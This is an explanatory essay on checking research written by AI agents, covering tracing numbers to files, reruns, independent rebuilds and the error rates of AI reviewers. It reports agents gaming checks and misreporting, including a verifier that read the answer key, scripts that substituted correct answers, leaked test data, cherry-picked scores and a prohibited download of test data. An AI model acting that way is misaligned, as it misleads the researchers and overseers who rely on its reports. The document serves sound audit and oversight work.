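In an experiment on diamonds, AI agents held back a result that looked successful. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in which agents choose a question, develop the theory and run the experiment. The agents worked with tiny defects in diamond whose spins respond to microwave pulses. The light the defects give off shows their spin state. The agents derived that predicting the response to any sequence of up to L pulses requires L² + 1 calibration measurements, or 10 for three pulses.

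To test this, they planned to measure 10 calibration sequences and predict the signal for four others. The agent acting as principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same four values, so a success would not have supported the theory over interpolation. In the revised design, the theory predicted a clear contrast between the four signals, while interpolation predicted a contrast of zero.

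The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should not change the signal, so any difference is spurious, as in a negative control. The agents saw differences both in the main sequences and in a single reference pulse that they measured repeatedly. The principal investigator declared the run inconclusive.

The agent in charge of the instrument traced the problem to drift. The signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The experiment alternated every ten minutes between two programs with different phase shifts, so the programs sampled the drifting signal at different times. The agents had created this weakness by replacing an earlier plan for randomised 66-second cycles with this schedule.

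They first tried alternating every 30 seconds, and the controls failed again. Switching the phase within a single program solved the problem. The final six-hour run, with the sequences in randomised order, passed every control and accuracy criterion. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a unit, against a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

Several features of the set-up made this outcome more likely than in the many runs where agents note a flaw and keep the conclusion:

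- **A rule fixed in advance.** Any run that failed a control counted as inconclusive, however accurate its predictions. The agents also had to lock their predictions before analysing the four target signals, and they kept the criteria unchanged after the failure.
- **Separate roles.** The agent that judged the result, running on GPT-6, did not operate the instrument. Claude Fable 5 did that.
- **A rehearsal with planted errors.** Another agent tested the decision rule on simulated experiments, 20,000 for each case, including one in which a pulse had the wrong phase.
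- **The ability to measure again.** The agents could change the experiment and collect new data, which was the only way to find out whether the drift mattered.

The fixed rule was probably the most important, because it left little to argue about once the controls had failed. But the study has no comparison with the same agents working without the rule, so this is a guess.

The case is also weaker evidence that controls catch false findings than it first appears, because the second run supported the same prediction as the first. The controls only delayed a claim that was probably true. The case is a single investigation, described by the people who built the system. The principal investigator judged the measurements from written reports, while the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer, so the investigator could have missed an error in preparing those reports.

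Most research agents work from downloaded data and cannot repeat the original measurement. They can still adopt the fixed rule and the separate roles, and they can usually request the data again.

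## Rebuilding the result from the source

Replication has three levels. Someone can trace every number in the paper to the file it came from, rerun the agent's code on the saved data, or independently rebuild the result from the original source.

Tracing and rerunning both start from data that the first agent saved, so neither can remove a data artifact. If a row limit cut off the posts from January to September, the paper's numbers will still trace perfectly to the incomplete data, and the rerun will show the same false surge in October. A rebuild can remove the artifact only if it gets the data in a way that avoids the fault. The table shows which faults each level can reveal.

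| Fault | Tracing | Rerun | Rebuild, same source | Rebuild, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number belongs to a different run | Yes | Yes | If the difference is large | If the difference is large |
| The analysis code has a mistake | No | No | Usually | Usually |
| The request hit a row limit | No | No | If the new request differs | Usually |
| The source has lost records | No | No | No | If the other source kept them |

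### Tracing each number to a file

Tracing comes first because it takes little work, and because rebuilding a number is pointless if the agent copied it from the wrong file. Such mistakes are common. *Beyond fabrication* reports on a hand-labelled sample of 256 numbers from 18 of the 135 papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were results, of which 158 could be traced and 53 could not. Of the untraceable results, 47 appeared in the agent's files as something else, such as the result of a different experiment, and the other 6 did not appear there at all.

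The sample deliberately oversampled numbers that a program found easy to verify. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong source. One paper reported a competing method's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds. Even the 6 missing numbers may not be invented, since an agent can compute a value while writing and never save it.

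Two members of the research team did the labelling, and they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled (a kappa of 0.89). Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. The same annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed 5, always towards "wrong source", so the sample may slightly understate the problem.

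An obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. This accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many values that almost anything turns up somewhere. The researchers built a stricter program that also compares words. Let C be the set of words around a number in the paper, and E the set of words that label a matching entry in the results files. The score for that entry is

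|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

Suppose the paper has eight relevant words around the number and the entry's label has four. If all four also appear in the paper, the score is 4 / √(8 × 8) = 0.5. If only one does, the score is 1 / √(11 × 8) ≈ 0.11, just below the program's minimum of 0.12. The program also scores up to ten false values close to the real one, and certifies the number only if it scores higher than all of them.

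The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were traceable. But 80 of the 126 results it did not certify were also traceable, so a missing certificate does not show that a result is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable results. It also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the program certified 7.

The researchers then ran the program on 99 of the 135 papers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra, though it had finished only four of these, and 14% in papers by Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark's AI judge had rated Opus 5.5 almost as highly as OpenAI's other model. That judge applied only two or three traceability tests per paper, so it may have checked correct headline numbers and missed errors in other numbers. Its pass mark was also subjective, as a second AI judge with the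 same instructions passed 12 papers in a sample of 30, while the original passed 6.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to be traceable through recorded steps to an original source. A citation must lead to a real publication that supports the statement, and a number must lead to a recorded output such as a log. The description of a method must match the code, and a conclusion must follow from other claims that meet the standard.

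ScientistOne, a research agent built around this standard, records the log line each number came from as it writes. A program then compares each number with its log line and accepts a difference of up to 5%. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched. Most of the other 12 were false alarms. For example, the program read the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result.

Tracing a reported number back to a log stops one step too early to catch a data artifact. A count of zero posts in May passes this check if the log contains a zero, even if there were posts that the agent failed to fetch. Tracing the count further, to the request that fetched the data and the number of rows the source should have returned, would help more.

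### Rerunning the code

Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five agent systems, on five problems in computer engineering. All the systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reran each system's final code and compared the score with the one in the paper. They left one problem out of this score check because its scores depend on the computer's speed. They also checked whether the code broke the task's rules, whether the references existed, and whether the described method matched the code.

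| System | Score reproduced | Rules broken | References invented | Method matches code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

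The comparison favours ScientistOne because its developers also designed the audit and adapted the rival systems to the tasks. Meng and colleagues attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations to a poor fit between that system and these tasks.

One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but its final code scored 22.79. The higher figure came from a side experiment in which the agent had removed part of the method. The same kind of mix-up explains four of that system's seven failures. Meng and colleagues call it cherry-picking, although one of the four papers reported a score lower than the true one.

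A rerun can fail even if the original result was right. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because they needed helper files that the system had not included with the final code.

A result can also be wrong even when the rerun succeeds. One of the five problems was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier processing when reading it. In one DeepScientist paper, the program moved values between columns, which raised the score but ruined the table. The paper still passed the score check because the rerun scrambled the table in the same way. Only two of the five AI judgments of the code flagged the problem, so the audit did not count it as a broken rule.

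The five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* show the same limit. In each run, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a paper, and a reviewer using Claude Opus 5.5 reran the study from its records before the agent revised the paper. The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five first drafts but also raised 40 criticisms, and the most important ones concerned what the numbers meant.

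In one study, the agent tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar patterns of flooding. The summaries seemed to help, but randomly shuffled ones changed the result by about as much. The agent had planned this control and written a rule for such a case, but did not apply the rule in the draft's abstract. After the review, the agent rewrote the main result to say that a benefit from the summaries "was not established".

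Another study compared ways of re-checking sample locations to estimate changes in Swiss crops. A database of farmers' declarations supplied both the true answers and the results of the simulated checks, so the simulated checks always matched the true answers. The code can run without failing and still leave out the errors real inspectors would make.

To avoid such problems when choosing a question, the agents were supposed to ask whether each candidate's main result would follow from definitions or from how the data are produced. The system's developer added this check because the problem was the most frequent leading criticism in reviews of earlier test runs. But the agents judged their own candidates, and nothing enforced the check. In 19 of 20 later reviews by other AI models, the reviewer still considered the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

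A reader of a finished result can also ask what the data would have looked like if nothing had happened in the world. For the discussion site, the 250-row limit would have produced the October surge even without a newsletter.

### A community of 936 agents

Agents have also traced and recomputed results on a much larger scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 papers in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) lists the study as *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, published on 19 November 2026.

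The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per paper, to the files behind them. In audits, agents reproduced every headline finding they tested from the saved files. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. They did better than the agents in many of the runs by Fei and colleagues, which noted a serious flaw but left the conclusion unchanged. But the number of corrections does not show how many errors remained.

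The ledger could not prevent data-artifact findings. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Every point on such a plot can link to the correct file, and recomputing the plot from those files gives the same collapse. To catch the error, someone has to open the files and see that they contain error messages.

Several other faults came to light only when an agent looked at the code. The community had its own journal, and when its referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code behind three submissions. It found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes:

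- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

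Referees who read only the text noticed flaws in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objections to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Running code was more informative. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The scripts overturned the main conclusion for 77 of 156 major criticisms and 24 of 120 minor ones. About half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion, which a reader could not have known from the criticisms alone.

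Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research. According to Maier, the ratings came from two AI models that read only the text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The replication process may explain the first laboratory's advantage, but that laboratory could have differed from the others in other ways too.

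### What 150 analyses of the same data showed

A rerun should give almost exactly the same number, but a rebuild involves new choices, so someone has to decide how much disagreement to expect. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, measured such disagreement among 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Claude Opus 4.6. They gave every agent the same trades and quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked how much six features of the market had changed per year. Each agent worked alone and wrote its own code.

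The agents then revised their work twice, first after receiving written reviews from two AI reviewers and again after seeing the five papers that the reviewers had rated highest. The table shows the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year.

| Feature | Median at first | Width at first | After AI review | After top papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
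| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Trading volume is the clearest example of why the estimates differed. Ninety agents measured the dollar value of trades and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. The price of SPY rose substantially over the decade, so the dollar value could grow even as the number of shares traded fell. The agents within each group agreed closely, with widths of 0.25 and 0.11 points. By contrast, the instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed.

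The choice of statistic also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, all 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, while 87 of the 100 Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. Two copies of the same model may therefore agree simply because they tend to choose the same statistic.

Although 44% of agents changed at least one estimate substantially after the written reviews, the estimates did not move closer together, because different reviews pushed agents in different directions. The top papers had a much stronger effect because every agent saw the same five, but agents often copied a method without a good reason. The top papers disagreed on how to measure trading volume, and 78 of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were no more "correct"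 than the first ones.

A mismatch between a paper and a rebuild does not prove that the paper's result is an artifact. If the paper reports that volume grew by 6% and the rebuild shows a fall of 5%, both figures may be correct because they measure different quantities. The first step is to compare the definitions behind the two figures.

Agreement does not rule out an artifact either. All 150 agents received the same prepared files, so a trading day missing from those files would have been missing from every analysis. The agents also all relied on rules for deciding whether the buyer or the seller started each trade, which are needed to estimate the realised spread or the price impact of individual trades. Such rules are known to work poorly for SPY, and no agent checked how well its own worked.

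Seeing the top papers increased the agents' reliance on that step. At first, 60 agents measured price impact with the Amihud ratio, which divides price changes by trading volume and does not depend on who started a trade. After seeing the papers, 58 of them switched to measures based on individual trades. The estimates moved closer together, but more of them depended on the same unchecked rule.

### Why a different source is better

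A constructed example shows how much the choice of source can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a result is real. If it is real, a rebuild from the same source will confirm it 95% of the time. If it is an artifact, a rebuild that uses the same service and the same defaults will still confirm it 90% of the time. After a successful rebuild, the chance that the result is real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

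The reader has learned almost nothing from the rebuild. Now suppose the second agent uses a separate source, and a rebuild from it confirms an artifact only 10% of the time. The rebuild may also confirm a real result less often, say 80% of the time, because the source defines or records things differently. After a successful rebuild, the chance that the result is real is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 89%. If the rebuild fails, the chance is still 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 18%, so the failure needs an explanation before anyone rejects the result.

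The two sources have to record the events independently. A website that republishes data from the discussion site's data service will have the same gap, but old copies of the discussion site's pages in a web archive might not. In the Nigerian case, another catalogue built from news reports could also have counted reports as kidnappings. Police records would avoid that error but miss kidnappings that nobody reported to the police.

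If no second source exists, the agent can retrieve the data from the same source in a different way. For the 2014 Ebola sequences, people using the database's website found the records that Claude Sonnet 4 had missed. A bulk download, a different page size or a separate request for each month can also avoid a row limit. None of these methods will recover records that the source has deleted.

### A protocol for a rebuild

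The following steps begin with the cheapest checks, so that a rebuild starts only from a claim worth the effort.

1. Write the claim as a question, leaving out the answer. Define the measure, the dates and what counts as one event. "Did the number of new posts per month change during the year?" is suitable, whereas "Did activity surge after the newsletter?" gives away both the result and the explanation. Decide in advance how large a difference would count as a disagreement.

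2. Trace the main numbers to their files, and check that each file describes the right run, measure and group. Open the files and read some of the entries, in case they contain error messages.

3. Rerun the code in a clean workspace on the saved data, after deleting the old results. This shows whether the code and data are complete, and whether they produce the number in the paper.

4. Choose a source that recorded the same events separately. If there is none, choose a different route to the original source.

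5. Give the work to a second agent, preferably one that uses a different model. It may see the question, the definitions and the source's public documentation. It may not see the first agent's paper, result, explanation, code, saved data, retrieval log or self-review, or the work of any other agent on the same question. Even the direction of the result can influence which method it chooses, and the old request can lead it to repeat a missing setting.

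6. Enforce these limits through access controls. In a trial run, Gao and Xiao's agents read one another's reports because they shared a file system, so the researchers put each agent in a separate container. If the first paper is online, block it too, since an agent with web search may find it.

7. Have the second agent save its data, retrieval log and estimate before it learns the first result. It should not revise them afterwards to match.

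8. Compare the two studies in the order in which the data passed through them: the number of records, their identifiers, the values and finally the estimates. Records that only one agent retrieved are often the quickest clue.

9. If the estimates differ, run each agent's code on the other's data. Suppose the October surge appears whenever either program uses the first agent's data, and disappears whenever either uses the second agent's. The cause is then in the data. If the result changes with the program instead, the cause is in the code or the definitions.

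10. Fix the cause and repeat the comparison. Averaging the estimates would only mix a correct number with a wrong one, and asking the agents to reach a consensus could make them agree on the wrong one.

The analysis itself can be quick and inexpensive. In Gao and Xiao's study, an agent's first analysis took a median of 53 minutes and cost $3.17 in model use, although the researchers had already supplied the data. Finding a separate source and fetching the records may take longer. If nobody can get those records, the paper should claim only what the original source returned, for example "the service returned no posts from before October", and state that no independent source has confirmed the result.

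## How much human and AI reviewers catch

Few papers will be independently rebuilt, so most readers rely on reviewers. A reviewer who can search the run records finds many more errors than one who sees only the manuscript. But most studies of reviewers count errors that make a paper contradict itself or its own files, and a paper with a data-artifact finding may contradict neither.

### Review with and without run records

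*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether an AI auditor could detect four faults in research by AI agents: picking favourable benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics, and using test scores to choose which experiments to report. The auditor was right in 51% of cases when it saw only the paper, which is about what guessing would achieve if half the papers were faulty. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it had the logs and code.

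Accuracy alone does not separate missed faults from false alarms. Luo and colleagues also report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flags that are correct). F1 rose from 0.48 with the text alone to 0.75 with the run records. If half the papers were faulty, the accuracy and F1 scores together would imply that the auditor found 45% of the faulty papers from the text alone and wrongly flagged 43% of the sound ones. With the run records, it would have found 78% and wrongly flagged 30%. The records would then have improved detection more than they reduced false alarms, which would still have been common.

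Luo and colleagues gave two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented task of learning a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. Both agents sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or generated their own, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote. A reviewer can't detect this from the paper alone, but one with the code can find the line that dropped the rows.

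In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by planting the errors themselves. Their research agent had built a program to classify variable stars, which change in brightness. They took 50 claims from its final report and altered 25 to make the results look better. They did this five times, with a different selection of claims each time. An auditor using GPT-5.6-Sol then tried to find the altered claims. Its average F1 was 0.965 with the run records and 0.268 with only the report.

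An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67. This one scored 0.268, so it missed most of the altered claims. If at least half of its flags were correct, it caught only about 15–18% of those claims. This is not surprising, because a sentence with an inflated percentage reads as well as the original.

Reviewers benefited from the run records mainly when they had help searching them. Queen and colleagues planted errors in another paper and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. The four who had only the paper and code reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The other four, who also had the full run records and an AI agent that could search them, reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched.

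Some of the unmatched problems may have been real errors that nobody planted, so these numbers may understate how well the reviewers without the agent did. The size of the difference between the groups is also uncertain, because each had only four people. But an hour with the code was clearly too little for the reviewers without the agent to find most of the planted errors.

Access to the files can also change which papers look best. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer science papers each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript, scored the papers on a scale from 0 to 10. Papers by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 the reviewer gave a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Papers by Codex, running GPT-5.4,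 averaged 4.93.

The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code and logs. The average score fell by 0.85 for Claude Code's papers and by 0.42 for Codex's, which reduced Claude Code's lead from 0.52 points to 0.09. The researchers also checked the papers by hand and found numbers that did not match the files in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's, and 77% of those by the third agent, Kimi Code. They judged that none of the papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

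The fall in scores does not measure the effect of the files alone, because the reviewers changed too. The Stanford reviewer was also poor at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. On 200 human-written ICLR papers, it scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average, whereas the human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points. The hand check is stronger evidence because checking whether a number matches the results file takes little judgment.

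An AI reviewer can read run records fairly quickly. Lee and colleagues used about 63 hours of computer time to evaluate the 135 papers in their benchmark, or 28 minutes per paper. The agents had taken more than 14 hours on average to produce each paper.

### How many planted errors AI checkers find

AI checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark for checking studies of public policies such as taxes and subsidies, built on a codebook that classifies the errors such a study can contain. On papers with a single error, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, detected the error around 30% of the time. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July. The rise from 30% to 99% took about eighteen months. The lowest price of achieving a 50%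 detection rate also fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

The 99% detection rate applies only to papers with one error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that detection falls when a paper contains several errors, and their tests with two errors do not yet include all the newest models. Papers by research agents often have more than one error, so 99% is probably too high for them.

The figure also has no matching measure of false alarms, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest detection rate when they chose it. They also found that the checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

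The 99% also doesn't show how well a checker finds data artifacts, because it is a single rate for errors across the codebook. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give the example of a paper whose authors say they downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, and argue that a good checker should verify this. But a checker could confirm the download happened and still miss that the service returned only some of the rows.

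Detection rates were lower in a test on astrophysics and machine learning papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers. Each altered copy contained up to four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. The table shows the percentage of these errors that some of the reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with software that checks calculations.

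| Reviewer | All errors | Numbers | Citations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3 | 79.5 | 18.2 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0 | 91.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3 | 79.1 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3 | 57.8 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 11.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |

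The Stanford reviewer found 40.7% of the errors. Two small models trained specifically to review papers found almost none, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

These results suggest that "an AI reviewed this paper" means little without the model's name and instructions. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's rate but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

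The citation errors are the most like data artifacts, because a reviewer may have to look outside the paper to find them. A misquotation of an earlier study can be consistent with the rest of the paper. Skepthical has to retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims, which probably explains why it led the other models on citation errors in astrophysics. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the other models seemed able to recall the literature without retrieving it. No model can recall how many records a particular request should have returned, so a reviewer looking for missing rows has to check the data source.

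Reviewers found most of the number errors, but these errors are less relevant. Zubeldia and colleagues edited the text of each paper, for instance by swapping two digits or making percentages add up to more than 100. Such changes create a contradiction that a careful reader or a short program can find, while a row limit, as in the 12-month example, does not.

### Evidence buried in the run records

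Even when the run records contain the right value, an auditor may not find it. Queen and colleagues repeated their test with altered claims from two other systems, the research agent Kosmos and a coding agent that had worked in a loop on the same star data. Auditors missed more of the altered claims from these systems, especially auditors that used weaker models.

One report said 58.7% of stars had data in a particular colour band, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the dataset's summary pointed to another file instead of giving the number. Another report said a program confused two rare types of star 34% of the time, when the correct rate was 43%. The correct rate was in the output of a notebook, a file that mixes code with its results, but not in the main results table. Five of 9 auditors caught the error.

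Omissions can be harder to find than wrong numbers. The coding agent had warned that it used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. Queen and colleagues deleted the warning from the report, and all three auditors missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the records, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

DiscoveryAgent's records were easier to audit because the system saves each step with a summary of the result. Part of this advantage may have other causes, since the researchers built the system and the claims differed between the three reports. However, they found the same pattern after accounting for the difficulty and type of the altered claims.

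The examples suggest putting the key entries of the retrieval log beside the result they support. If the row limit appears only in a log file not mentioned in the paper, an auditor may overlook it, as these auditors overlooked the star data.

Audits can also uncover problems that nobody planted. During a study of proteins, an audit agent traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to a download of the test data, which its instructions prohibited. The download was in the records, but the final report alone might not have revealed the problem. The researchers restored the work to an earlier point, blocked the download and reran the later steps.

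### False alarms

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 studies by research agents and excluded 92 because the data, code or report was missing. They found at least one inconsistency between the report and the code in 28 of the remaining 96. The most common were programs that worked differently from the report's description (10 cases) and leaked test data (7 cases).

The researchers then compared three AI auditors, all using GPT-5.4. They built ReAgent, which lists the claims in a report, looks for the matching code and runs the experiments. Static-Audit, which they adapted from Luo and colleagues' method, reads the code without running it. The third, Codex, is a general coding agent. The counts below are derived from the published accuracy and detection rates for inconsistencies in the code.

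| Auditor | Inconsistent studies found, of 28 | Sound studies flagged, of 68 | Flags that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 30% |

Static-Audit caught every inconsistent study, but it flagged 94 of the 96 studies in total. Codex flagged 68% of the inconsistent studies and 69% of the sound ones, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart. Access to the files therefore does not guarantee a useful review.

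The false-alarm counts may be somewhat too high, because any real fault missing from the reference answers would count as a false alarm when an auditor reported it. To establish those answers, three Claude models searched for possible issues, and three of the researchers checked what the models found and inspected the studies in which the models found nothing. The comparison may also be unfair to Static-Audit, because the original method looks for other kinds of fault.

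Rerunning the code was not a sufficient check either. In 33 of the 96 studies, rerunning the experiments reproduced the reported numbers, but in 8 of those 33 the report was inconsistent with the code. In one study, the rerun failed because a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page instead. This fault resembles a data artifact, since someone had saved whatever the server returned. Unlike a truncated list, it was easy to notice because the program could not use the file.

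Reviewers have much better precision when they read published papers written by people. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in machine-learning papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%. *CMU Paper Reviewer* compared individual review comments and found that 82–86% of those by three AI models were factually correct, compared with 92% for the highest-rated human reviewers and 79% for the lowest-rated. The AI models' comments were, on average, slightly more significant than those of the highest-rated human reviewers.

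These percentages are per comment. If a reviewer makes ten comments on a sound paper and each has a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 80%. A rule that rejected every paper with an objection would therefore reject most sound papers. Someone has to check whether each objection affects the main result, for instance by running code, as some agents did in the community of 936.

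In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that an analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), a computer scientist, replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of these were false alarms caused by the AI's mistakes. Durrett also pointed out that the 872 errors came from a detailed check of only 659 papers, or about 1.3 "major errors" per paper. The announcement mentioned about 150,000 indexed papers and 50,000 audited ones, but the audit looked only for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and AI-written text.

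Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who works with Durrett, examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a study comparing simulated galaxies with observations. The AI flagged the reported agreement as dependent on mixing different calibrations, which are ways of converting measurements into the quantity of interest. Torrey thought the study's statement of agreement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. He also found that the AI's "correct" version relied too heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid.

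The dispute does not provide a false-alarm rate, because Torrey examined only a few claims and chose papers he knew. If the 872 claims were as reliable as the mistakes reported in *To Err Is Human*, about 146 would be false. The true number could be much higher, because experts agree more easily that an equation is wrong than that an interpretation is too generous.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports better results from using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, including one of his own, and he found that all five were real. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the precision extends down to about 48%. He could check each reported mistake by reading the proof, and a suspected row limit can be just as easy to check.

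### Errors that many reviewers miss together

Using several AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Combined, the eight models' reviews still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised.

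The models probably find many of the same weaknesses and miss many of the same ones. If eight reviewers each missed 60% of the weaknesses independently, only about 2% would be missed by all eight. For independent reviewers to miss 33–47% together, each would have to miss 87–91% alone. *CMU Paper Reviewer* similarly reports that AI reviewers overlapped with one another much more than human reviewers did, and that three AI reviewers together covered only about half of the humans' specific criticisms.

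Some human criticisms are wrong, so the models were sometimes right to leave one out. Wei and colleagues' main measure also gives no credit for problems that only the AI reviewers noticed. The panel was still useful by another measure, since its ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together, but no closer to the human ratings. Gao and Xiao's agents likewise converged on shared methods without becoming more accurate. Agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and it is better to collect opinions separately.

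Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this difference is expected because the conferences based their decisions on those human reviews. The result shows that AI reviews can lead a whole panel of models to the same decision, but it does not show that the decision was wrong.

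Human reviewers may not catch what AI reviewers miss. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. The earlier comparisons they cite had mixed results. Human reviews raised more detailed and varied points on 119 articles at one medical journal, while editors at another preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on most criteria. Even a well-argued review can miss a data artifact, and several rounds of human peer review missed the coding error in the divorce study.

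### What these rates mean for a paper that passes

None of the detection rates in these studies measures data-source artifacts separately. The tests cover altered text, claims that conflict with the records, and code that does not match a report. Shen and colleagues have a category for fabricated datasets and found no cases of it. They have no category for real data that a source cut short or filled with placeholder values. They note that a study can be consistent with its own code and still rest on flawed assumptions.

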